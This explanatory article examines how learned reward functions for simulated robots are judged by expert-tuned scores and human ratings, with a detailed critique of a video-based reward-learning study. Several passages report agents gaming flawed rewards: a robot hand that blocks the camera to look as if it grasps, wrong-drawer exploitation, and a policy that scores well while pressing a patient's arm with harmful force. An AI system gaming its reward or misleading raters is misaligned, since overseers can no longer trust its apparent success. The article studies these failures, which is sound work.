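# Judging a learned reward by an expert-tuned score and by human ratings

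## What is a learned reward, and why is it hard to check?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that assigns these numbers is the *reward function*. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that captures what they want, so researchers infer one from demonstrations, videos or people's judgements. The inferred rule is called a *learned reward*. It should lead the agent to the *intended behaviour*, which is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A learned reward is hard to check because researchers usually don't have the correct reward to compare it with; if they did, they would have had little reason to learn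 one.

Take a humanoid robot in a physics simulator that should run like a person in a video. Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos*, set this task: the robot has to run forward on flat ground as fast as possible, with the gait that the video shows. At each time step $t$ the simulated robot is in a state $s_t$ (the position and speed of its torso, the angles of its joints and so on) and takes an action $a_t$ that moves the joints. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. One recorded run of the policy is a *rollout*, and the *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards:

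$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. It leaves to chance any aspect of behavior that $R$ doesn't measure. If $R$ is only forward speed, lurching gets the same reward as striding properly at the same speed.

A designer can add terms by hand until the stride looks right, but this is slow and the result is often disappointing. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. The robot did flip, but its backflips were "a lot less elegant" than those of a version trained on about 900 human judgements, which took a rater less than an hour to give.

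### Four ways to learn a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and works backwards, from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), along with its main difficulty: a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration at all. An algorithm therefore needs some further assumption to choose among the candidates. The widely used maximum-entropy method, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present it, assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability

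$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Good trajectories are then likely and poor ones rare, though never impossible. The algorithm adjusts $R$ until the actual demonstrations become as probable as it can make them.

Videos don't record actions or joint angles, so methods that learn from video mostly look for visible signs of progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Some train a model to score later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to the goal. Others use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. They measure how well a frame matches a description of the task, or ask the VLM whether the task is complete and use the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.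 Others train a VLM further on robot videos with progress labels. Scoring by time works well for a task such as closing a drawer but poorly for running, because a runner's tenth stride is no closer to completing the task than the second.

People can also compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed raters two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. To turn such choices into a reward $\hat r$, they used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

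$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

If the two clips have equal total reward, the probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is 50%. It rises to 73% if clip 1 leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Real raters make mistakes even when the gap is wide, which the formula does not allow for, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the answers were random. More fundamentally, people may not add up rewards over a clip at all. Yu and colleagues describe a rival model in which people judge how far the actions fell short of the best ones available.

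In the newest of these approaches, a language model writes the reward function as program code. For the running humanoid, Mahesheka and colleagues had a VLM compare the video of the person with a rollout of the robot and describe the differences. A second language model used the description to write new code, the robot trained again, and the cycle repeated. The first version of the code rewarded forward speed and subtracted penalties for unsteadiness, strained joints and large actions. People can read the code and find mistakes in it. For example, a later version has a term meant to reward a slight forward lean, but it uses the torso's rotation speed instead of its angle.

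### From intention to observed behaviour

All four methods share a sequence of steps:

intention → demonstration → learned reward → trained policy → observed behaviour

(With preferences, the raters' choices take the place of the demonstration.) Something can go wrong at every arrow.

A demonstration conveys the intention behind it imperfectly, mostly because it leaves out information. The instruction for the humanoid contains two aims, top speed and a human gait, and a clip of ten or fifteen seconds cannot show which matters more when the fastest gait looks wrong. The demonstrator may also be bad at the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that demonstrations made their agent worse at the driving game Enduro, and attributed this to the expert's relatively poor play.

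Inferring a reward from demonstrations has two separate weaknesses, which Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse mathematically in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first is the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. A runner may swing the arms for balance, to save energy or out of habit. A reward for the swing itself and a reward for saving energy can fit the same footage, and more footage of the same runner will not show which is right. On a robot with heavier arms, the two rewards could produce different movements. The second weakness is that standard methods assume the demonstrator acts nearly optimally, is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at a constant rate. Psychologists and economists have found that people don't behave this way, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward.

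Training can then go wrong in two opposite ways. It may fall short, leaving the robot with a clumsy habit even though a real run would have scored higher. Or the robot may learn to score well on a reward that has a hidden flaw. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured a case of the second kind with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The learned reward was Robometer, a model that scores camera images of each attempt. Before this training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's own signal of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

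Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. The figure was only 54%, little better than chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer one. Most failures made no progress and were easy to tell from successes, which raised the average. Someone who watched only the success rate during training would also have seen no sign of a problem.

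A person watching the behavior can also misjudge it. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot that should have grasped an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed that illusion by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. But some things aren't visible from any camera angle, such as how hard the running humanoid's motors are working.

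A test of the behaviour tests this whole chain at once. The VLM described the humanoid's first attempt as a shuffle, with its feet on the ground and its arms swinging too high. The cause might have been a reward that favoured shuffling, or training that never found a running gait. Checking whether running well earns a higher return under the same reward would help, but that requires a rollout of this robot running well, which the training was meant to produce.

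An agent can also behave well under a wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and the reward looks perfect. When A is out of reach, the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least. The humanoid might likewise run well on flat ground under a reward that would make it do something absurd on a slope. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training a policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that when researchers do judge a reward by the policy, better performance alone does not show that the reward is faithful.

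### With and without a true reward

How much a behavioural test can show depends on whether there is a true reward to score the agent against. In what Christiano and colleagues call *quantitative* evaluation, the rater prefers whichever clip has the higher total under a known reward function. The researchers hide this function from the agent, let it learn from the comparisons alone, and then use the function to score the result. In *qualitative* evaluation there is no such function, so the researchers state a goal in ordinary language and a person judges how well the agent fulfils it.

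Their quantitative tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to an agent trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the qualitative tests, they taught one robot to do backflips, another to move forward on one leg, and a driving agent to keep level with other cars. The evidence for these behaviors is videos and short descriptions. The driving agent stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the episode but had trouble when the background changed.

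A method that recovers the true reward on tasks where it is known may still fail on tasks where it isn't. Success on the known tasks is some evidence for the method, since one that failed even there would deserve little trust. But the reward is known on those tasks because somebody managed to write a formula for it. In the robot tasks, every reward was a quadratic function of quantities such as distance, position and speed. Nobody knows whether the reward for "runs like this person" is anywhere near as simple, and the difficulty of writing it down suggests that it may not be.

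Knowing the formula also lets researchers fit the test to it. The original robot tasks penalised large joint forces. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters cannot see such forces. That was reasonable, but it removed from the benchmark a case where what is desirable differs from what is visible. Their written instructions also told raters to judge the one-legged robot first by its movement to the right and then, to break ties, by its height, which nearly describes the reward function. On the ant-like robot, human feedback beat perfect answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour an upright posture. Nobody can give raters such a rule for a human gait, so they have to rely on their own idea of what running looks like.

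The rater is often a program instead of a person. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used a synthetic rater, which answers according to the game's true reward. This makes it easier to run many trials, but the program doesn't get tired or misread clips as a person might. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that people answer less directly than synthetic raters, give fewer answers and make errors. In the Atari games of Christiano and colleagues, human feedback often did only about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels.

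The humanoid task is qualitative, like most tasks people would want a learned reward for. Researchers fall back on two measures for such tasks. An *expert-tuned score* is a formula over the agent's states that an expert adjusts by trial and error until optimising it produces behaviour that looks right. In a *human rating study*, people watch rollouts and score them or choose between them. Mahesheka and colleagues used both.

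## How have both yardsticks been applied to a reward learned from internet videos?

The running humanoid was one of three simulated robots for which Mahesheka and colleagues learned rewards from short internet clips. The others were the Ant, a four-legged robot paired with clips of spiders, and ANYmal, also four-legged, paired with clips of a dog. There were five tasks: spider walking and spider jumping for the Ant, running and split landing (coming down from a jump with the legs spread) for the humanoid, and hopping for ANYmal.

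Written as an optimisation problem, the aim is to find the reward $R$ whose trained policy looks most like the video:

$$\min_R \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(D^e, D(\xi(\pi_R))\right)\right]$$

Here $D^e$ is the expert video, $\pi_R$ is the policy trained on $R$, $\xi(\pi_R)$ is a rollout of that policy, and $D$ turns the rollout into a video. The *imitation loss* $L$ measures how much the two videos differ. Nobody has a formula for $L$, so the method uses a VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in its place. GPT-4o then uses the VLM's comments to rewrite the reward code. After five rounds, the method returns the last reward. The VLM also gets a one-line description of the task, so the reward does not come from the video alone.

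In a printed example for spider jumping, the first reward combined forward speed, an upright body and a bonus for rising quickly, and subtracted a penalty for fast joint movements to soften the landings. The Ant vibrated in place. The VLM suggested that the penalty might be blocking the movements a jump needs. GPT-4o removed it, made the bonus easier to earn and added a reward for height. The Ant then leapt into the air and flipped over. The third version dropped the height reward, penalised spinning, and rewarded forward speed plus half the vertical speed. Vertical speed is negative on the way down, so that last term nearly cancels out over a whole jump, leaving mostly a reward for moving forward without tipping over.

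In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025) later applied the same division of labour to a simulated body driven by muscles. They prompt the VLM to check first whether the body completed the task, and to consider the finer points of the motion only once it has.

### The score and the ratings

Reading the reward code does not settle whether the finished robot moves like a spider. Mahesheka and colleagues therefore used a score that an expert had tuned to bring out the key features of the animal's motion. They then took each policy that had trained on a learned reward, computed its expert score, and divided this by the score of the policy that had trained on the score itself:

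$$S = \frac{S_{\text{expert}}(\xi(\pi_R))}{S_{\text{expert}}(\xi(\pi_{S_{\text{expert}}}))}$$

If the expert's policy earns 200 points and the policy from the learned reward earns 150, the normalised score is 0.75. A ratio like this is only meaningful if zero points means something, which depends on the formula. Mahesheka and colleagues take a higher score to mean that the robot moves more like the animal, and treat the score as the negative of the missing loss $L$.

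For the second yardstick, ten participants watched the robots and rated each from 0 (no relation to the motion in the video) to 5 (very similar motion). The clips included policies trained on the expert's score, and these "always ranked at top". Mahesheka and colleagues offer this as proof that the score is valid. The ratings are therefore used both as a second measure of the learned rewards and as the reason for trusting the expert's score.

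The strength of the evidence depends on what "always" covers. The participants gave marks, not ranks. If every participant gave the expert's policy the top mark on every task, fifty judgements would agree. If the policy only had the highest average mark on each task, there are five results, and individual participants may often have preferred another robot.

### What the learned rewards had to beat

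The main baseline, Eureka, comes from *EUREKA* by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) and doesn't require video. A language model reads the simulator's code and a written task description, then writes a batch of candidate rewards. A robot trains on each candidate, and the search selects the best one using a score called a *fitness function*. The language model then receives the winning reward, along with statistics from the robot's training on it, and writes the next batch.

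Mahesheka and colleagues gave Eureka fitness functions that they call "rudimentary". The function was forward velocity for spider walking and human running, and forward velocity plus the absolute value of vertical velocity for spider jumping. They reject these functions as measures of the result because agents exploit them without learning the intended motion. Ma and colleagues had already found evidence of this problem for running. They trained one humanoid on a reward that Eureka found using forward progress as its fitness, and another on a reward shaped by a person's written comments. The second ran somewhat slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

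The function for dog hopping is even further from the task. It comes from Ma and colleagues' ANYmal exercise, in which the robot follows target velocities. It measures only how far the robot's movement and turning depart from those targets, so a robot that trots at the target velocities gets a perfect score without hopping.

The fitness function for split landing seems to have the wrong sign. It adds up how far each leg is from a right angle at the hip and how far each knee is from straight, so a perfect split scores zero and anything else scores higher. Eureka looks for the highest fitness, which makes a perfect split the worst possible result. This may just be a misprint, since the dog-hopping function also adds up errors but has a minus sign in front. If the code had the same mistake, Eureka was searching for poses far from a split, and outperforming it on that task means very little.

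Another baseline, *Human as VLM*, kept the rest of the method but had a person watch the videos and write the comments, to test whether the VLM's feedback was as useful as a human's.

### Why Eureka-GT lost on its own measure

The most informative baseline is Eureka-GT, which used the expert-tuned score as its fitness function. The VLM method still outperformed Eureka-GT on that score, even though Eureka-GT had used it to select its rewards.

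Eureka-GT was not aiming at the wrong target, then. Nor was a good reward impossible to write, since the expert's formula, used directly as a reward, gives a normalised score of 1 by definition. But Eureka only finds out how a trained robot scored. It does not see the formula behind the number, and has to find a reward that does as well by writing candidates and trying them out. How far it gets depends partly on how many it can try, and the methods differed widely in this:

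| Method | Feedback on the behaviour | Rewards per round | Rewards tried in five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM method | VLM's written comments | 1 | 5 |
| Human as VLM | a person's written comments | 1 | 5 |
| Eureka-GT | expert-tuned score | 4 | 20 |
| Eureka in this comparison | simple fitness function | 8 | 40 |
| Eureka as Ma and colleagues ran it | the task's own fitness function | 16 | 80 |

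Ma and colleagues also ran each search five times and kept the best result, so their figures come from up to 400 candidates per task. Mahesheka and colleagues averaged over five runs instead. Eureka-GT therefore used a small fraction of the search that had made Eureka successful. More candidates would probably have raised its score, because Eureka keeps the best reward found so far.

The small number of rewards tried can't be the whole explanation, though, because the VLM method tried even fewer. More likely, it got more information from each one. A language model can infer from a score of 0.4 that the robot did badly, but a comment that the Ant is vibrating on the spot also shows what to fix. Ma and colleagues found something similar within Eureka. When they removed the statistics on the separate parts of the reward and left only the fitness values, performance on one group of tasks fell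 by 28.6% on average.

Mahesheka and colleagues conclude that their result proves a search guided by a VLM is effective. The result is good evidence of that for searches this short, but it does not show that the VLM's rewards describe a spider's walk better than the expert's formula does, or that Eureka-GT would still lose with 400 candidates. They also take the difference between the two versions of Eureka to show how much the choice of fitness function matters. Eureka-GT had half as many candidates as plain Eureka, which supports that reading. But only Eureka-GT selected its rewards by the measure used for the comparison.

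### The results, and the missing details

By the expert's score, the VLM method beat Eureka on all five tasks and did about as well as the version with a human in the VLM's place. Mahesheka and colleagues take the participants' ratings as confirmation that the method matches a human expert at imitating the animals. They also describe details viewers can check in the footage: the Ant crouches before it jumps, and the humanoid spreads its legs on the way down while using its arms to stay stable. They chart the scores but give no figures in the text for the differences between methods or the variation between runs.

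The most convincing result is that the normalised score rose from round to round of the search on two tasks. The printed prompts give the VLM the videos, the reward code and the values of the reward's components, but not the expert's score. The VLM's comments therefore helped raise a score that it couldn't see, which would be unlikely if they were useless. On spider walking and human running, splitting the work between two models also did better than having the VLM write the reward code itself.

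Neither the appendix nor the project page of Mahesheka and colleagues contains a formula for the expert's score on any task. The appendix does contain the prompts, Eureka's fitness functions and two example runs. Without a formula, a reader cannot tell whether the running score has a term for the arms, or how far speed can make up for an odd gait.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that also has a language model rewrite reward code after a VLM has watched the robot, but it starts from written instructions instead of videos. One instruction asked the Ant to crawl sideways like a crab, with its body low and stable. The new system scored 48% on a measure of leg coordination and a rival scored 65%, yet human viewers preferred the new system to the rival methods taken together. Readers can find a possible reason for the disagreement in the measure's published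 definition. The measure checks whether the legs on each side move together while the robot travels sideways, and it limits vertical and turning motion, but it doesn't check how low the body is.

Sadikoglu and colleagues also kept the choice of the final policy separate from the tests they reported. The older study, by Mahesheka and colleagues, is stronger in one respect, because they repeated each search five times. Sadikoglu and colleagues report the spread from three runs of one selected policy, which doesn't show how much luck affected the search.

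Researchers can also check what a model has extracted from a video before any robot trains on it. In *Video2STL* (2026), a VLM proposed 11 formal rules for how a running robot should move, from a video of a dog on a treadmill. The researchers could implement ten of them. They tested these on 50 recordings of a robot that already trotted well, and kept a rule only if the robot satisfied it at least 95% of the time. This test removes rules that no good robot would follow, but it also removes any rule that is true of the dog and not of that particular robot. It also requires a robot that can already do something close to the task, and there may be no such robot for a spider's jump or a split landing.

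Mahesheka and colleagues report less about the ratings than about the score. They don't say who the ten participants were, how far they agreed, or whether they knew which method had produced which clip. They also don't say how many clips they used per method or which of the five runs the clips came from. If they picked each method's best run, the ratings describe its best performance, while the scores describe its average. Ma and colleagues gave more detail about their own small study. Their 20 viewers were students who had no part in the research and saw the two videos in random order.

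The expert adjusted the score until the robot trained on it looked right. The score may not rank other robots correctly, including those that fail in ways the expert never saw. Another ten people might have given different ratings. The participants may also have missed the same things as the expert, since both judged the robots by eye against the same few seconds of video.

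## What does a high expert-tuned score establish?

Once an expert has written a score, applying it to another robot takes almost no effort. This matters because reinforcement learning results vary between training runs, so researchers need many runs to tell a better reward from a lucky one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares Eureka with other methods in which a language model writes and revises rewards. Most of these methods train 40 policies per search. With 21 tasks and five or ten searches per task, a full test of one such method takes 180 searches and produces 7,200 trained policies, too many for a panel of viewers to watch.

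At this scale, a computed measure can detect differences that nobody would notice on video. In one experiment, the researchers spread 80 candidate rewards over five rounds, with most of them either early or late, and measured how often the robot completed its task. The completion rates under the two schedules differed by about one percentage point, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much larger than three points.

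A formula also gives the same rollout the same score every time, and it can include quantities viewers cannot see, such as the force in a joint. If the researchers publish the formula, which Mahesheka and colleagues did not do, readers can see term by term how a robot got its score. A high score over many runs is therefore good evidence that the robot reliably does what the formula measures. Establishing whether the formula measures the intended behaviour is much harder.

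### Right at the top, wrong further down

Researchers usually justify an expert-tuned score by pointing out that a robot trained on it looks right. This tests the score only at its maximum, or as close to the maximum as training came. The robots they want to compare were trained on learned rewards and mostly score lower. To compare those robots, the score needs *ordering validity*, the ability to rank many different behaviours correctly.

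Suppose an expert wants a humanoid to run like the person in a video. The expert's score gives 16 points for each metre per second of forward speed, and up to 20 points for alternating the legs. Here is how four robots would do:

| Behaviour | Speed | Legs alternate | Score | Rank by score | Intended rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | 5 m/s | always | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow jog | 2.5 m/s | always | 60 | 3 | 2 |
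| Fast two-footed hop | 5 m/s | never | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| Standing still | 0 m/s | never | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest-scoring robot is the one the expert wants. But the expert prefers a robot that jogs to one that hops, while the score gives the jog 0.6 and the hop 0.8. A learned reward that produced the hop would therefore score higher than one that produced the jog.

Raising the leg bonus from 20 points to 50 would correct this, because the jog would then earn 90 points and the hop would still earn 80. But the run comes first with either bonus, so an expert who looks only at the finished robot sees the same run both times and has no reason to change anything. Viewers who rank the expert's robot first, as Mahesheka and colleagues' viewers did, don't reveal the error either, because they confirm only that the run beats each of the other three, which the score already ranked correctly.

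Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of ordering validity, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and the researchers count the pairs on which the reward function agrees ($P$) and disagrees ($Q$). If there are no ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

The rank correlation coefficient runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The four robots make six pairs, and the score orders five correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This is fairly high, but the incorrectly ordered pair may be the only one that matters for comparing two learned rewards.

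An expert who tunes a score does see more than the final robot. Earlier drafts of the score may have produced hops and shuffles that the expert rejected. But usually nobody checks that the final formula ranks those rejected robots properly, though this would take little work if the researchers kept the recordings. CARD, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers, makes a similar check on new rewards. It keeps successful and failed rollouts from earlier rounds, and doesn't train a robot on a new reward unless that reward scores the successes above the failures.

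Bad ordering also occurs in practice, near the top of the scale. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Among 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The raters were two of the researchers, so their judgements could partly reflect their own taste, but hardly anyone would accept rocking in place as walking or crawling.

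How well a score ranks behaviour depends heavily on the task. The same two raters also judged whether each robot had completed its task. On Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score (1 would mean identical rankings). On HumanoidBench, the correlation was only 0.26. Part of that gap probably comes from the raters, since forward speed is hard to judge by eye when the gait is poor.

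A high score also reveals little about the learned reward itself. The researchers used a distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues to measure how far rewards written by language models were from the benchmarks' own. Over five rounds of revision, the written rewards mostly did not get closer to the benchmarks' rewards. Closeness was also nearly uncorrelated with the score, at −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

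### What a normalised score of 0.8 means

Mahesheka and colleagues used a ratio that gives a robot 0.6 if it earns 60 points and the expert's robot earns 100. If the expert adds a 100-point bonus for staying upright to the end, and both robots do so, they earn 160 and 200 points. The ratio rises to 0.8, although neither robot moves any differently.

The bonus does not change which robot is better. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by the same positive number, preserves their order. But the bonus does change ratios of returns, and this can change which method ranks first when researchers average those ratios over several tasks. Suppose method X scores 0.6 on one task and 0.8 on another, while method Y scores 0.8 and 0.5. X is ahead on average, by 0.70 to 0.65. If the second task gains the survival bonus, X's score there rises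 to 0.9 and Y's to 0.75, which puts Y ahead on average, by 0.775 to 0.75.

When scores are negative, a higher ratio can even mean worse performance. A score that subtracts points for errors might give −1 to the expert's robot and −2 to another. Dividing the second score by the first gives 2, which suggests that the second robot did better, although it made twice the error.

Plain ratios are nevertheless in use. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides an agent's score by the average score of a standard learning algorithm, with nothing subtracted. A common remedy is to subtract what a robot earns by acting at random:

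$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{target} - \text{random}}$$

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) lists a target of 700 points for HumanoidBench's crawling task, where random movements earn 273. A plain ratio would give random movements a score of 0.39, while the formula above gives them 0. On the running task, random movements earn only 2 points against the same target, so the two methods give nearly the same scores.

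If the expert's robot earns the most points the formula allows, no other robot can score above 1. A robot that moved more like the spider in the video than the expert's robot did would lose points wherever the formula and the video disagree. If the expert's robot fell short of the maximum, another robot could score above 1. That would show that the reward it was trained on was easier to learn from, but it wouldn't be evidence that the robot matched the video more closely.

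Ma and colleagues used a more careful formula for Eureka on the tasks whose measures had different units:

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

All three terms are results on the task's own fitness function, such as running speed. *Human* is the result of training on an expert-written reward, and *Sparse* is the result of training on the fitness function directly. If Sparse reaches 5, Human 8 and the new method 9.5, the normalised score is (9.5 − 5)/(8 − 5), or 1.5. A constant bonus cancels out, which removes the first problem.

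But the score becomes unreliable when the expert's reward hardly helps. With Human at 5.1, the same method scores 4.5/0.1, or 45. If Human came out at 5.2 in another set of training runs, the method would score 22.5, so the result now depends mostly on noise in the denominator. If Human falls below Sparse, at 4.9, the method still scores 45 but the expert's own reward scores −1, so a score of 1 no longer means "as good as the expert".

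Ma and colleagues ran into extreme values, so they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks. This average produced their headline figure, a 52% improvement over human experts. The upper limit keeps one extreme score from dominating the average, but the choice of 3 affects the result. If a score of 3 counts as a 200% improvement, each task at that limit adds about seven percentage points to the average. The lower limit hides how badly a method did on any task where it scored below 0.

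*Co-Design Gym* (2026) sets the top of its scale at each task's theoretical maximum instead of using a trained policy as the reference point, so new results can't shift it. Several of these maxima are far above what any robot is likely to reach, so a low score on those tasks may be close to the best achievable. On one group of tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* instead assigns a score of 1 to the best method in the comparison, so adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores.

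### Scores fitted to one learning algorithm

The behavior of the expert's robot depends on both the scoring formula and the learning algorithm. If the behavior looks wrong, the formula may be bad, or this particular algorithm may have failed to learn from a good one. Experts who tune by trial and error change the formula in both cases. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

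Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true measure of an agent's performance is how many of its 200 steps it spends not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true measure.

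They then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. When they lowered the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. The correlation never exceeded 0.12 in the four comparisons of settings, so a reward's rank under one setting was almost useless for predicting its rank under another. Switching between four learning algorithms gave similar results on a smaller set of 107 rewards, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

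In the most extreme case, agents trained on one reward spent a total of 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison with more agents, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was likely to shrink because they had picked the case for being extreme, but it remained very large. These totals cover all of training, so a reward that works well but slowly also scores badly.

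Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this grid. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and chose one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them rejected a reward with which an algorithm earned 138,092 steps and chose one with which the same algorithm earned 1,031.

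Many participants also forgot that rewards add up over time and rated each state only as better or worse than the others. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems reasonable for a state that is neither the best nor the worst. Under that reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

The same thing can happen to an expert-tuned score for a robot. An expert might add points for lifting the feet because the robot otherwise never learns to walk. Those points are fine for training, but when the score is used for evaluation, they favour robots that follow the expert's hint over robots that reach the goal in another way. The normalised score can also be biased because its denominator depends on how well a robot trained on the expert's formula performs. A training algorithm that suited that formula less well would produce a weaker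 expert robot and so raise the other robots' normalised scores. In Eureka's case the bias went the other way, because Ma and colleagues trained every robot with settings chosen to suit the human-written rewards.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Only the first would then be used to measure performance.

Tuning against a ranking may help too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. They all saw pairs of clips with an expert's preferences, and the return that their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment coefficient after every change. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically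 significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Tuning was also slow, as even the participants who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average.

### Eight checks on a formula

Some mistakes in a score can be found without training an agent on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on training simulated cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail and could estimate the total reward of a whole drive for nine of them.

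| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | points for how the agent acts instead of what it achieves | clear cases in 13 of 19 papers |
| Wrong preferences | a ranking that nearly everyone would reject | 7 of 9 rewards put crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | a tolerance for accidents that people would not accept | none of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
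| Loopholes | points for behaviour that nobody wanted | no blatant case; one car kept to the centre of a race track |
| Missing outcomes | something people care about that earns or costs nothing | no count |
| Double counting | two terms for the same outcome | no count |
| Trial and error | weights that the designers tuned by watching agents | all 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

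Failing any of the first four checks shows a real fault. The other four are warnings.

The check on risk needs some explanation. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 4 points, so this reward prefers it to a parked car. The break-even point is one crash in six drives. Knox and colleagues calculated the same point for each of the nine rewards and compared it with accident statistics. Even the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

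Designers may have a reason to keep the crash penalty lenient. If it is too large, an agent that still drives badly learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent gets better. A lenient penalty may therefore make sense early in training, but it is unsuitable for judging a finished car.

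Knox and colleagues also found no spectacular loopholes in the trained cars' behavior. They suggest that tuning by trial and error had removed them, because a designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward. Yet most of the same rewards ranked a crash above a parked car, an error that designers didn't correct because tuning didn't require them to compare the two.

Missing outcomes can be just as hard to notice. One task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has a robot scratch a patient's itch in simulation. One policy scored well on the task's main reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored badly on a separate reward meant to reflect what patients prefer. A video might not have shown the problem, but a reader who knew to look for a force penalty could have noticed that the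 main reward's formula lacked one.

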